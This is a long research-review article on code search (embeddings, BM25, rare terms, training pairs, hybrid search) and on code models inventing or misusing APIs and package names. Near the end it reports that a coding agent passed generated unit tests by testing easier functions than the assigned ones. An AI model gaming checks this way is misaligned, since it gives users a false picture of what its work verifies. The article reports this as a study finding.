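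Suppose that an embedding model were blind to what these edits mean, so that each one raised or lowered the similarity to the query at random. If the four edits acted independently, the right function would beat all four copies with probability

(1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.06

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 11% and Gemini Embedding 2, the best model, got 33%, so the vectors carry some information about the bugs. Gemini Embedding 2 got 68% when each query had only one buggy copy, where guessing would give about 50%. Larger errors were no easier to detect. When Kapoor and Khan combined up to four bugs in one function, the four models they tested still scored an average buggy copy at least as high as the correct function nearly half the time.

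The vectors move a lot when the renaming tests change only a function's names, but hardly move when Kapoor and Khan change its behaviour and keep the names. Both results suggest that the embeddings rely on names, but they have different consequences for search. Many search systems use embeddings only to pick a short list of candidates, which a slower model or a set of tests then checks. With the best model, the right function always ranked in the top ten despite the buggy copies, so a later check could still find it, whereas a function that drops to 288th place because of its names never reaches that check.

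## Why do rare terms fail to match, and do more text-code pairs help?

Searches can also fail because people often describe code in words that the code doesn't contain, a problem known as vocabulary mismatch. *QUICKAR* (2018) illustrates it with three Stack Overflow questions about locating memory leaks, which each describe the same problem with a different verb ("create", "cause" and "track").

This problem also occurs in specialised fields. For *Scientific Code Search at Scale*, Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues (2026) collected 5,264 repositories of scientific software and asked scientists to write 219 queries for searching them. A scientist might search for "satellite image analysis" when the right tool's documentation calls it "remote sensing" or "geospatial processing". Another repository might offer a "CRISM data processing pipeline" without explaining that CRISM is an imaging spectrometer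 for Mars, so a query about Mars spectroscopy shares no words with that description.

The best model in this test, an embedding model trained on scientific literature, had an MRR of 0.87 for astrophysics, 0.52 for Earth science and 0.22 for planetary science. Pantha and colleagues attribute the high astrophysics score to standard terms that appear in both queries and documentation. The planetary science score is rough because it comes from only about 30 queries.

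Adding text to the index, including cleaned-up documentation and the content of linked web pages, raised the model's overall MRR from 0.448 to 0.530, but its planetary score only rose from 0.217 to 0.218. BM25 and a general-purpose embedding model did gain a little on planetary queries. More text therefore doesn't guarantee that an obscure term will match.

An older remedy is to add synonyms to the query. According to *A Systematic Review of Automated Query Reformulations in Source Code Search* (2021), many systems took them from WordNet, a database of English words. Such synonyms can add noise, because a word may mean something different in code. For example, a thesaurus might expand "string" to "twine". *Code Search* (2022) describes a popular alternative, placing ordinary words and identifiers in a common vector space. Embedding models do this for whole queries and code snippets.

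### What happens to a rare term in each kind of search?

A rare term helps BM25 only if the code contains the same word, so "unistr" wouldn't help it find the function that calls `decode`.

An embedding model can match different words with similar meanings, but it may fail to distinguish rare names. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), the query's vector often encodes the type of thing the query is about, such as a place, but not which place.

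In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared BM25 with DPR, an early embedding model for text, by searching Wikipedia for answers to questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25 returned a correct passage in its first 20 results for 72.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DPR. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 75.3% and 25.4%. DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse as names became rarer, while rarity affected BM25 less.

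Not every embedding model has this weakness. *Are We There Yet?* (2022) compared a different embedding model with term matching on almost 49,000 web queries. The embedding model did better, even when a query contained a word that was essentially absent from its training data. But the queries came from the same collection as its training queries, so it had seen many questions of the same kind.

In code search, embeddings also have a smaller advantage when the words shared by the query and the right file are rare. Xue and colleagues divided queries into quarters by the rarest word each shared with the right file. When both methods searched 1,000-character chunks, the embedding model led BM25 on average by 0.217 nDCG@10 in the quarter where that word was most common, but by only 0.050 in the quarter where it was rarest. When BM25 could index whole files, it led by an average of 0.046 in the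 rarest quarter.

Embedding models do use rare words. When Xue and colleagues replaced the five rarest shared words in each query with made-up strings, the embedding model's nDCG@10 fell by between a third and almost half. Most of the replaced words were ordinary English, so some of this drop may have come from making the query less meaningful.

### Descriptions and names as queries

Pantha and colleagues also built a test for finding individual functions and classes. It has 117,950 snippets of scientific code in seven programming languages and 119,720 queries. About 62% of the queries are docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to functions and classes. The others are just the name of a function or class. The table gives the MRR, counting only the first ten results:

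| Method | Function docstring | Class docstring | Function name | Class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| INDUS-SDE, trained on scientific text | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| INDUS-Retriever, trained on scientific text | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| SFR-Embedding-Code, specialised in code | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, general-purpose | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

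The general-purpose model beats both the code specialist and the science specialists in every column. Training on a field's literature evidently doesn't teach a model how that field's terms appear in code. The models differ in size, design and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

The low scores on names are probably due more to the design of the test than to abbreviations such as `calc_snr` ("snr" stands for signal-to-noise ratio), which is the explanation Pantha and colleagues give. They replaced the queried name with a placeholder in the code, so BM25 had almost nothing to match and its score of 0.01 was almost inevitable. They also checked the parts of each name against an English dictionary, which probably removed many abbreviations. These columns therefore measure how well a model can guess a hidden name from the rest of the code, which is much harder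 than searching for the exact name of a class that is visible in the code.

The same design may explain some of the differences between languages. Qwen3's MRR was 0.66 for C++, 0.33 for Java and 0.26 for Matlab. BM25 scored 0.18 on C++ but only 0.05 on Java and 0.04 on Matlab, which suggests that most of the Java and Matlab queries were hidden names.

### How text-code pairs train an embedding model

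A text-code pair consists of a description and the code it describes. During training, the model processes a batch of pairs and computes the similarity between each description and every piece of code in the batch. The description's own code is the positive, and the other pieces of code are negatives. The usual training objective is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) )

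Here s⁺ is the similarity between the description and its own code, and the sum runs over that code and all the negatives. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suresh, Reddy and colleagues (2024) set it to 0.07 in *CoRNStack*. The fraction inside the logarithm is the positive's share of the total, and training adjusts the weights to bring that share closer to 1.

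Suppose the description is "upload a file to Google's storage". The right function has a similarity of 0.6, and the only negative is a function that sorts a list, with a similarity of 0.1:

exp(0.6/0.07) ≈ 5,279 and exp(0.1/0.07) ≈ 4

share ≈ 5,279 / 5,283 ≈ 0.999, so loss ≈ 0.001

The model has almost nothing left to learn from this comparison. Now add a function that uploads a file to Amazon's storage, with a similarity of 0.5:

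exp(0.5/0.07) ≈ 1,265

share ≈ 5,279 / 6,548 ≈ 0.81, so loss ≈ 0.22

The Amazon function is a hard negative, which is code that doesn't match the description but that the model scores as similar to it. The loss pushes each negative's similarity down in proportion to its share of the total, so it pushes the Amazon function down about 300 times as hard as the sorting function. Random batches contain few hard negatives, so researchers search for them.

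A hard negative can be a correct answer that nobody labelled, and training then teaches the model to treat it as wrong. To reduce this risk, Suresh and colleagues discarded any negative whose similarity to the description was more than 95% of the positive's.

The loss also explains why a term that appears in no pair gains little. Each token has its own vector at the model's input, and training adjusts that vector only when the token appears in a batch. Most of the other weights are shared between all inputs, so the model can still get better at reading queries in general. It can also learn something about a rare word from subwords that occur in other words. But the loss rewards the model for connecting "unistr" with `decode` only if some pair contains both.

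### Better pairs or more pairs?

The easiest pairs to collect come from existing code with docstrings, but many docstrings describe their code badly. Suresh and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate 10,000 randomly chosen pairs from each of several datasets. It rated the code as fully answering the description in 55.8% of pairs from CodeSearchNet, the data behind GraphCodeBERT, and in 52.9% of pairs from The Stack v2, a much larger collection. These are one small model's ratings, but they suggest that a large share of the pairs train models on weak or wrong connections between text and code.

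To build CoRNStack, Suresh and colleagues filtered pairs from The Stack v2 with an existing embedding model. They kept a pair only if its code was one of the two snippets most similar to its docstring, with a similarity above 0.7. This left 21 million pairs in six languages, and the judge approved 77.1% of them.

They then measured the effect of each step by training on a tenth of the data, and finally trained on all of it. The scores are MRR × 100 on CodeSearchNet and on AdvTest, a harder Python test:

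| Training data | CodeSearchNet | AdvTest |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth, unfiltered | 56.7 | 37.6 |
| A tenth, filtered | 63.3 | 39.2 |
| A tenth, filtered, with the hardest negatives | 71.4 | 48.6 |
| A tenth, filtered, with varied negatives that get harder over time | 72.7 | 50.8 |
| All 21 million pairs, same method | 77.9 | 59.5 |

Filtering and hard negatives together added 16 points on CodeSearchNet, while using ten times as many pairs added about 5. On AdvTest, filtering and hard negatives added 13 points and the extra pairs added 9. More pairs help on average, but the choice of pairs and negatives mattered more in this experiment. The final model has 137 million parameters and outperformed CodeSage-Large, which is almost ten times larger and scored 71.2 on CodeSearchNet.

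The filter would discard some of the rare-term pairs that could have taught the new model the most. If the existing model doesn't connect "unistr" with `decode`, for example, it gives that pair a low similarity, and the filter throws it out. Suresh and colleagues don't break down their results by how common the terms are, so it's unclear how much this matters.

### A specialised field: 1C:Enterprise

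Chesnokov and Mingazov tested how much a large set of text-code pairs from one field helps. The field was 1C:Enterprise, a business software platform used mainly in Russian-speaking countries. Its programming language has Russian keywords, and its code is full of accounting terms and names of platform objects.

There was no open set of labelled pairs for 1C code, so Chesnokov and Mingazov made their own. They took 784,058 different pieces of code from public GitHub projects and had Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, write a Russian query for each. The prompts specified various lengths and styles, from a few keywords to a full question. Most prompts prohibited copying identifiers, but one type allowed it so that the training data would also include searches for a specific function or object. They then added one hard negative to each pair, which produced 784,057 triplets of query,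 right code and wrong code.

They used these triplets to fine-tune USER2-base, a Russian text embedding model with 149 million parameters, which took about 7.5 hours on one A100 processor. The test consisted of 3,413 real questions with their answers, 2,883 from forums and 530 from a catalogue of code snippets. The table gives nDCG@10, and "macro" is the plain average of the two groups:

| Method | Forum | Catalogue | Macro |
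|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.2865 | 0.3334 | 0.3099 |
| USER2-base | 0.3670 | 0.6190 | 0.4932 |
| EmbeddingGemma, not tuned on 1C code | 0.3720 | 0.7080 | 0.5404 |
| USER2-base after fine-tuning | 0.4617 | 0.7366 | 0.5992 |

The improvement of 0.106 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.125) doesn't seem to come from memorised test questions. When Chesnokov and Mingazov removed every test example that overlapped with the training data, the tuned model's macro score was 0.6011.

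Tuning helped, for example, with a query for a "string description" in a table of values. The right code creates a `ОписаниеТипов` ("type description") object, which 1C code uses to specify that a column holds strings. The tuned model ranked this code first, while BM25 and all the other embedding models did not rank it in their top ten. Such platform objects are likely to recur throughout a large collection of 1C code, so the model had many examples from which to learn what they are for.

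The tuned model did worse on the query "Произношение текста голосом", roughly "speaking text aloud". The right code uses a Windows speech component:

```text
Voice = Новый COMObject("SAPI.SpVoice");
Voice.Speak("Привет!");
```

`Новый` means "new" and "Привет" means "hello". COM is a Windows technology that lets one program use components of another, and SAPI is Microsoft's speech interface. USER2-base ranked this snippet first before fine-tuning but outside the top ten afterwards. The base model could apparently connect the Russian word for "voice" with the English names `Voice` and `Speak`, and fine-tuning weakened that connection.

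Chesnokov and Mingazov describe the component as rare but don't report how many training pairs mention it. Training made three passes over the data in 9,189 steps, so a term found in only one query would have appeared in three steps. The other steps could change the shared weights using only examples that didn't contain the term.

Similarly, the right snippet for a query about compressing a long string fell from first place to 32nd. These two failures are hand-picked examples, and the study doesn't count how many queries got worse. Gains outweighed losses on average, but that average doesn't separate common terms from rare ones.

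### Can BM25 fill the gap?

An obvious way to protect rare names is hybrid search, which combines an embedding model with BM25. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and uses only the ranks:

fused score = 1/(60 + rank in BM25) + 1/(60 + rank in embedding search)

When Chesnokov and Mingazov fused the top 100 results from each method, the tuned model's macro score fell from 0.5992 to 0.4300. They suspect their version of BM25 split 1C code into words too crudely to isolate identifiers and error messages.

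The formula also makes such a drop likely when BM25 is weak. If the embedding model ranks the right snippet first but BM25 doesn't have it in its top 100, its fused score is 1/61 ≈ 0.0164. A wrong snippet that both methods rank 50th gets 2/110 ≈ 0.0182 and moves ahead of it. Any snippet that both methods rank 61st or better would also overtake the right one.

The catalogue contains only 530 snippets, so even two random lists of 100 would share about 19. That may be why fusion hurt most there, lowering the tuned model's score by 0.277, compared with 0.062 on the forum questions.

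Other tests of reciprocal rank fusion fit this explanation. All scores below are nDCG@10:

| Test | BM25 | Embedding model | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, development queries | 0.507 | 0.550 | 0.609 |
| Xue and colleagues, 91 new repositories | 0.432 | 0.533 | 0.551 |
| Pantha and colleagues, repository search | 0.388 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| Chesnokov and Mingazov, before fine-tuning | 0.310 | 0.493 | 0.391 |
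| Chesnokov and Mingazov, after fine-tuning | 0.310 | 0.599 | 0.430 |

Across five results from three studies, combining BM25 with the embedding model helped when BM25 performed almost as well as the embedding model and hurt when it performed much worse. That is too few results to establish an exact threshold.

A hybrid can give the weaker method less weight. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) did this on the entity questions from Sciavolino and colleagues. Its combination of BM25 and DPR, with a tuned weight, found a correct passage in the first 20 results for 73.3% of questions, compared with 70.8% for BM25 alone and 56.6% for DPR alone. Chesnokov and Mingazov didn't test a weighted hybrid, so one might still have succeeded on the speech query.

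### Can a language model supply the missing words?

Query rewriting changes the query without changing the search model. A language model adds or substitutes words that the right code is likely to contain. For "speaking text aloud", it might add `SpVoice` and `Speak`, which BM25 could then match exactly.

Xue and colleagues found that expanding queries with a language model helps BM25 mainly by adding identifiers. On descriptions of code changes from 2022, the embedding model scored 0.109 nDCG@10 higher than BM25. After a language model added likely identifiers, API names and error terms to BM25's query, BM25 led by 0.045. When the added text was ordinary prose without identifiers, the embedding model still led by 0.109. The full set of additions improved the embedding model by only 0.03 to 0.07, much less than it improved BM25.

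Replacing the query is riskier than adding to it. *Do not copy and paste! Rewriting strategies for code retrieval* (Gurioli, Pennino and Gabbrielli, 2026) used a language model to turn both queries and code into a common form, either code, pseudocode or plain language. On CosQA, a set of real web queries about Python code, four of five embedding models did worse with all three forms. Qwen3-Embedding, for example, fell from 0.38 nDCG@10 to at most 0.29. The fifth, a small model, improved from 0.04 to 0.15, which is still poor.

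The same technique worked much better when the query was also code, raising the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.74 on one test. Rewriting only the stored code avoids a language model call for every search, but it made results worse in 56 of 90 configurations. Rewriting each query as well took about 0.7 seconds per search.

A language model can only supply words that it connects with the query. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues tested this on general text in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025). They checked whether the language model could answer each query, then had it write a short answer passage, which they added to the query for BM25. On web queries from MS MARCO, this raised nDCG × 100 by 4.0 when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 1.1 when the model didn't. On Natural Questions, the added text helped in both cases, by 9.4 and 7.4 respectively.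 The language models in this study are old and small by current standards, but a newer one still couldn't know the names in a private library.

In BM25, a made-up identifier that occurs nowhere in the collection adds nothing to any file's score. A wrong guess can do harm if it matches a name elsewhere in the project. *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many systems restrict the added identifiers to names that exist in the code. This prevents invented names, but the language model can still choose the wrong existing name.

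### Which terms gain from more pairs?

The value of more text-code pairs depends on whether the model has to recognise a term or translate it. Sciavolino and colleagues fine-tuned DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions, using names that shared no tokens with those in the test set. The share of birthplace questions with a correct passage in the first 20 results rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost as high as with BM25. The model had therefore learned to match names it had never seen, when the same name appeared in both the question and the passage.

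More pairs can probably do the same for an unfamiliar class name that appears in both the query and the code, although this experiment used ordinary text. The improvement was also narrow. The average across all 24 types of entity question rose only from 49.7% to 56.2%, and the score on Natural Questions dropped from 80.1% to 62.8%. BM25 is usually simpler for exact names.

To match a term like "unistr", a model has to learn which code corresponds to it, because the code expresses the same idea in different words. The training pairs must therefore contain the term together with the right code, preferably many times. The 1C study suggests that several hundred thousand pairs can teach the recurring vocabulary of a field, but the speech example shows that matching on a rare term can get worse during such training. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix that, since common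 terms would still dominate the training.

Targeted pairs for the missing terms seem more promising, but someone has to know which terms are missing. Synthetic queries offer limited help because a language model given only the code will describe it in words it already associates with that code. If a company's staff call their billing system "Falcon" and the name never appears in the code, no number of synthetic queries written this way will teach the search model what "Falcon" means.

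## How often do models misuse or invent library APIs?

A model that writes code can call a function that no library contains. How often this happens depends heavily on the API. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got 6% of calls to common APIs wrong and 61% of calls to rare ones. Newer models do much better on the libraries that researchers have tested since, though they still make more mistakes on APIs that have changed.

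### Four kinds of wrong call

Three of the examples below come from Jain and colleagues, who tested calls to the cloud services of Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure). The outdated call is from PyTorch, a machine learning library.

| Error | What the model writes | What it should have written |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent function | `client.get_latest_upgrade_details(...)` | `client.get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress(...)` |
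| Wrong parameter | `client.complete_lifecycle_action(LifecycleHookToken=...)` | the same function with `LifecycleActionToken=...` |
| Outdated call | `torch.gels(...)` | `torch.linalg.lstsq(...)` |
| Existing function that does the wrong thing | `client.get_application_health(...)` | `client.get_deployed_application_health(...)` |

Calling a non-existent function or passing a wrong parameter usually stops the program with an error when that line runs. An outdated call may fail, print a warning or work normally, depending on the installed version of the library. A call to a real function that is wrong for the task often runs without an error, so only a test or a careful reader will catch it.

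### Rare APIs

Jain and colleagues built a benchmark called CloudAPIBench to measure how errors depend on an API's frequency. Its 622 Python tasks each need one particular AWS or Azure call. To estimate frequency, they counted how often each function's name appeared in AWS- or Azure-related files in The Stack v2. They classed up to 10 occurrences as low frequency, 11 to 100 as medium and more than 100 as high.

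A language model then turned each function's official description into a short comment, such as "Add a user to an IAM group". The prompt contains the imports, some set-up code and this comment, and stops at `response = client.` so that the model being tested must complete the call. A call counts as valid if it fits a dummy function with the right name and parameters. The test catches wrong names and missing arguments but not wrong argument values.

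The table gives the percentage of valid calls:

| Model | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80 | 52.67 | 12.36 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02 | 22.67 | 5.24 |

The smallest model here is nearly as good as the others on common APIs but almost useless on rare ones. Larger models seem to be better mainly at recalling names that appeared only a few times in their training data.

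GPT-4o's low-frequency score works out to 103 valid calls in 267 tasks. In 87 of the 164 failures, it called a function that doesn't exist. In another 55 it called the right function with the wrong arguments, and in the remaining 22 it called some other existing function. Calls to non-existent functions also made up more than half of the low-frequency failures for the other four models whose failures Jain and colleagues categorized.

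The frequency counts are approximate. A function's count includes uses of any function with the same name in another AWS service, and The Stack v2 is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training data, which isn't public. Rare functions may also be harder for other reasons, such as longer or less predictable names, although the sampling balanced the number of required arguments within each frequency group. Even so, a drop from 94% to 39% is too large for these factors to explain easily, and it appeared in every model. The same study found that documentation helped with rare APIs but could make results worse for common ones.

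### Why a model guesses a name

A name that occurs only two or three times in the training data hardly affects the weights, so the patterns the model learned from millions of other names have more influence.

Given the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", CodeGemma-7B wrote the non-existent Azure function in the table above, `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which is the first four words joined by underscores. This is a sensible guess, because libraries often name functions that way. For another comment in the benchmark, "Send DTMF tones to the current call", joining the first three words gives the correct name, `send_dtmf_tones`, also a rare function. Some of the valid calls to rare APIs are therefore probably good guesses rather than evidence that the model had learned the name.

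With a common API, the same model correctly wrote `complete_lifecycle_action` even though the comment was "Finish lifecycle action with specified result". It then made up the parameter `LifecycleHookToken`, apparently by combining two real ones, `LifecycleHookName` and `LifecycleActionToken`.

An earlier study, *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* (Zhuo, Du and colleagues, 2023), tested directly whether models had stored API names by hiding one token of a Python API name and having models fill the gap. It used nearly 80,000 APIs from the projects behind CodeSearchNet, GraphCodeBERT's training data. GraphCodeBERT's top prediction was right for 26% of names in calls and 31% in import statements, and no other model did better than about 30%. For the function `buildFITSName`, from a library for astronomy files, GraphCodeBERT's top prediction in an import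 statement was `buildFITSFile`.

These scores understate what the models had learned, because most of the quizzes gave no hint of the function's purpose. For example, nobody could work out from `callbacks.___installed(` that the missing word is `git`. But the wrong guesses, like those in CloudAPIBench, are plausible names.

In the training data, `response = client.` is followed by a name, and programmers almost never write in the middle of a line of code that they don't recognise a function. The model therefore gives nearly all the probability to names and almost none to saying that it doesn't recognise the function. CloudAPIBench also instructed chat models such as GPT-4o to output only the call, which left them no way to express doubt.

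Jain and colleagues found that API calls were more often correct when the model's confidence in the function name was higher. They measured confidence as the lowest probability among the name's tokens, so a name whose tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.3 would have a confidence of 0.3. Programmers don't normally see these numbers, and they can't tell from the code itself which names had low confidence.

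### Changed APIs

When an API has changed, the model may have learned the outdated name very well. PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated that in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A deprecated function still works for now, but its developers advise against using it and plan to remove it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, collected 145 replacements of deprecated APIs with newer ones from eight Python libraries. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that used an old API and 19,103 that used a new one. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models continue it. All seven sometimes wrote deprecated calls, and the surrounding code strongly affected which version they wrote.

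The study gives two reasons why models use deprecated calls. The calls remain in the training data, and nothing in the generation process indicates that they are deprecated. Earlier research cited in the study found that developers eventually updated only 22% of outdated API uses, so old calls disappear slowly. Wang and colleagues fixed more than 85% of cases for the open models by replacing the deprecated name with the new one and letting the model write the rest of the call. The models could therefore often use the new function once they had its name, but this method requires a list of replacements.

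Other tests specify a library version and run the model's code. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) has 328 problems based on breaking changes in 26 Python libraries. One problem asks for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The best models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems in one attempt, although the prompt gave the required version, which had usually come out before their training ended.

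Misra and colleagues chose problems in which the version matters, so their result doesn't mean that half of all code written for a specific version fails. A newer test, *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), goes further and excludes any task whose solution works in both the old and the new version. Such tests are good for comparing models, but their failure rates are a poor guide to everyday programming, where most calls don't involve a breaking change.

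Outdated calls may also account for fewer failures than these tests suggest. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored code twice, first accepting only current APIs and then accepting deprecated ones too. The best specially adapted model solved 26.83% of the tasks under the strict rule and only 4.88 percentage points more under the lenient one, so most of its failures had some other cause.

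### Newer models on changing libraries

The most detailed test of recent models is *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026). It covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, all widely used Python libraries. The newest model tested is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. For one task, the researchers removed a call from real code written for a known library version and asked the model to restore it. The prompt described the missing function and gave the version number.

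An automatic lookup in the library's history then sorted the answers. The table gives percentages for PyTorch APIs that changed, appeared or disappeared between versions, and a few percent of answers fit none of the columns:

| Model | Right function | Other function that exists | Function from another version | Function that never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
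| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.8 | 15.1 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.6 | 17.4 | 0.4 | 18.3 |

On NumPy, models mostly confuse real functions and seldom invent them, and the same is true of the best models on PyTorch. Cipollone and colleagues conclude this about models in general, but in the table, three of the six models invented functions more often than they picked a wrong existing one, and GPT-5.1 also did so by a small margin. The difference was much larger when models had to name a PyTorch function from its module and description alone. GPT-5.1 then invented a name 34.2% of the time and chose a wrong existing one 10.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 invented a name only 6.7% of the time.

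Some of the "wrong" existing functions may also be harmless. Libraries often have more than one function for the same job, and the test accepts only the one the original programmer used.

Functions from another version are rare in the table. Cipollone and colleagues explain that a model that doesn't remember the right function tends to use a common one that works in most versions. Outdated parameters are more frequent. When GPT-5.5 had to list all the parameters of changed PyTorch functions from memory, 6.3% of those it listed belonged to another version. In actual calls, only 1.5% of the parameters it used did, probably because most parameters are optional and the model can leave out the ones it is unsure of.

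Stating the version barely helped. On the changed PyTorch functions, GPT-5.5 went from 89.0% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77.2% to 77.1%, both within the margin of error. A version number only helps a model that has learned which functions belong to that version, and training on mixed code from all versions doesn't teach this well.

Averaged over all tasks and libraries, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on unchanged APIs and 86.1 on changed ones. The gap was widest for the newest releases. Part of the gap may be the frequency effect again, since these releases have had the least time to appear in public code. Cipollone and colleagues checked whether the models' training cutoffs explained the pattern and found that they didn't.

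The gap affects ordinary work less than its size suggests, because among the PyTorch functions in the real-code sample, unchanged APIs outnumbered changed ones by almost six to one. But all three libraries are extremely popular, and the test groups APIs by whether they changed rather than how often they occur, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would still fail on most of CloudAPIBench's rare functions.

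*Generative Compilation* (2026) includes a test with 30 small Rust projects that each depend on a change made after a model's training ended.

### API errors in five other languages

Most of this evidence is about Python, but *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) covers Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. Models have to write unit tests, short programs that each check one function, for code from real projects. The paper analyses the failures of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, first with little more than the function itself in the prompt and then with the whole file.

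They divide what they call API hallucinations mainly into non-existent libraries, non-existent functions and wrong arguments. Some errors are clearly guesses by analogy. In Julia, models called `len()`, the Python name for Julia's `length()`. In Go, models wrote `assert.NotError` instead of the testing library's `assert.NoError`.

Le Quang and colleagues report each subtype as a share of the API errors. Multiplying these shares by the overall error rates gives the percentage of all generated tests with each problem. Each cell shows the rate with the function alone, then with the whole file:

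| Language | All API errors | Non-existent library | Non-existent function | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.1 / 36.1 | 37.4 / 26.3 | 8.1 / 6.9 | 2.2 / 2.5 |
| Go | 18.9 / 14.4 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 13.4 / 12.3 | 1.0 / 1.5 |
| Julia | 47.9 / 50.1 | 15.7 / 19.4 | 16.5 / 19.6 | 15.7 / 11.0 |
| Ruby | 42.2 / 41.9 | 32.4 / 32.5 | 8.1 / 7.7 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| PHP | 35.6 / 40.6 | 31.6 / 37.5 | 3.6 / 2.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

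Le Quang and colleagues find that more context changes the mix of errors more than it reduces them across the board. In Go, non-existent functions became slightly less common, but their share of API errors rose from 71.2% to 85.9% because library errors almost vanished. The researchers take the higher share as a sign that models given the right imports go on to invent methods, but their table suggests that it reflects only the drop in library errors.

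The increase in PHP is also partly misleading. It comes mostly from GPT-OSS, whose API errors rose from 35% to 54% of tests while its syntax errors fell from 48% to 31%. A PHP test with a syntax error never runs, so any made-up names in it go uncounted. With fewer syntax errors, more tests ran, so more API errors could be counted. GPT-5.2 made fewer API errors in PHP when it had the whole file, but Claude made somewhat more.

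These rates aren't comparable with those for CloudAPIBench or LibEvoBench, because they also count errors in the project's own names. In one example, a Go test reads a field called `Occurrences` when the project's field is `occurrences`. The model was given only the function, so it couldn't have known the field's name. The researchers classified errors by matching patterns in the error logs, which may not always distinguish a library that doesn't exist from one that wasn't installed.

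### Single attempts and agents

Nearly all the rates so far come from tests in which the model writes one answer and can't run it. These include the CloudAPIBench and LibEvoBench scores, the 48% to 51% on GitChameleon 2.0 and the XREPOTEST error rates. LibEvoBench also turned off the models' extended reasoning. Repeating the test on PyTorch with reasoning turned on raised the scores, but the gap between changed and unchanged APIs still widened with newer versions.

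An agent that can run code can try again after inventing a function name, a mistake that would make a single attempt fail. If it calls the nonexistent `client.get_latest_upgrade_details`, Python raises an error that names the missing function. The agent can then list the functions `client` does have and choose one, which may take only a few seconds.

On GitChameleon 2.0, one round of feedback from a failed test raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 63.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 44.2% to 70.4%. Misra and colleagues also tested agents that could search the web, with and without the ability to run code. Running code helped in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo went from 41.7% to 55.3%.

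The improvement was larger on a sample of easy and hard functions from XREPOTEST, where Le Quang and colleagues compared single attempts with an agent, Claude Code, that used the same model and could explore the project and run its tests. With the agent, the share of tests that passed rose from 42.6% to 98.4% in Go, from 30.0% to 78.6% in Ruby and from 48.3% to 59.8% in PHP.

Some of the agent's tests passed without calling the right function. In PHP, the share of tests that directly called the function they were supposed to check fell from 98.9% to 27.6%, because the agent often tested easier functions instead. In Julia, several functions can share a name, and the type of the input determines which one runs. One test was meant to check a function that goes through a list backwards, but its input was an ordinary list, so it ran the forward version and passed without executing any of the intended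 function.

Cipollone and colleagues argue that single-attempt results still matter for agents, because an agent looks something up when it notices a problem, and a familiar function that still runs in the installed version doesn't cause a problem. They didn't test agents, so it is unclear how often such calls remain in finished code.

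## Why do models name packages that do not exist?

A call to an invented function fails when that line runs. An invented package name usually fails earlier, at installation, unless someone has registered a package under that name. Researchers call naming a nonexistent package "package hallucination". It often begins with a name that is correct in the code but wrong in the install command.

### Import names and package names

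PyPI doesn't require a library's import name to match its package name. For example, programs import the PyYAML package as `yaml`. The Python Packaging User Guide gives another example, Pillow, an image library that programs import as `PIL`. Pillow began as a copy of an older library called PIL, and its developers kept the import name so that existing programs could switch easily. Package names are unique on PyPI, but several packages can provide the same import name.

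OpenCV, a library for computer vision, shows how a model can go wrong:

```text
import cv2                  correct import
pip install cv2             no such package
pip install opencv-python   correct installation
```

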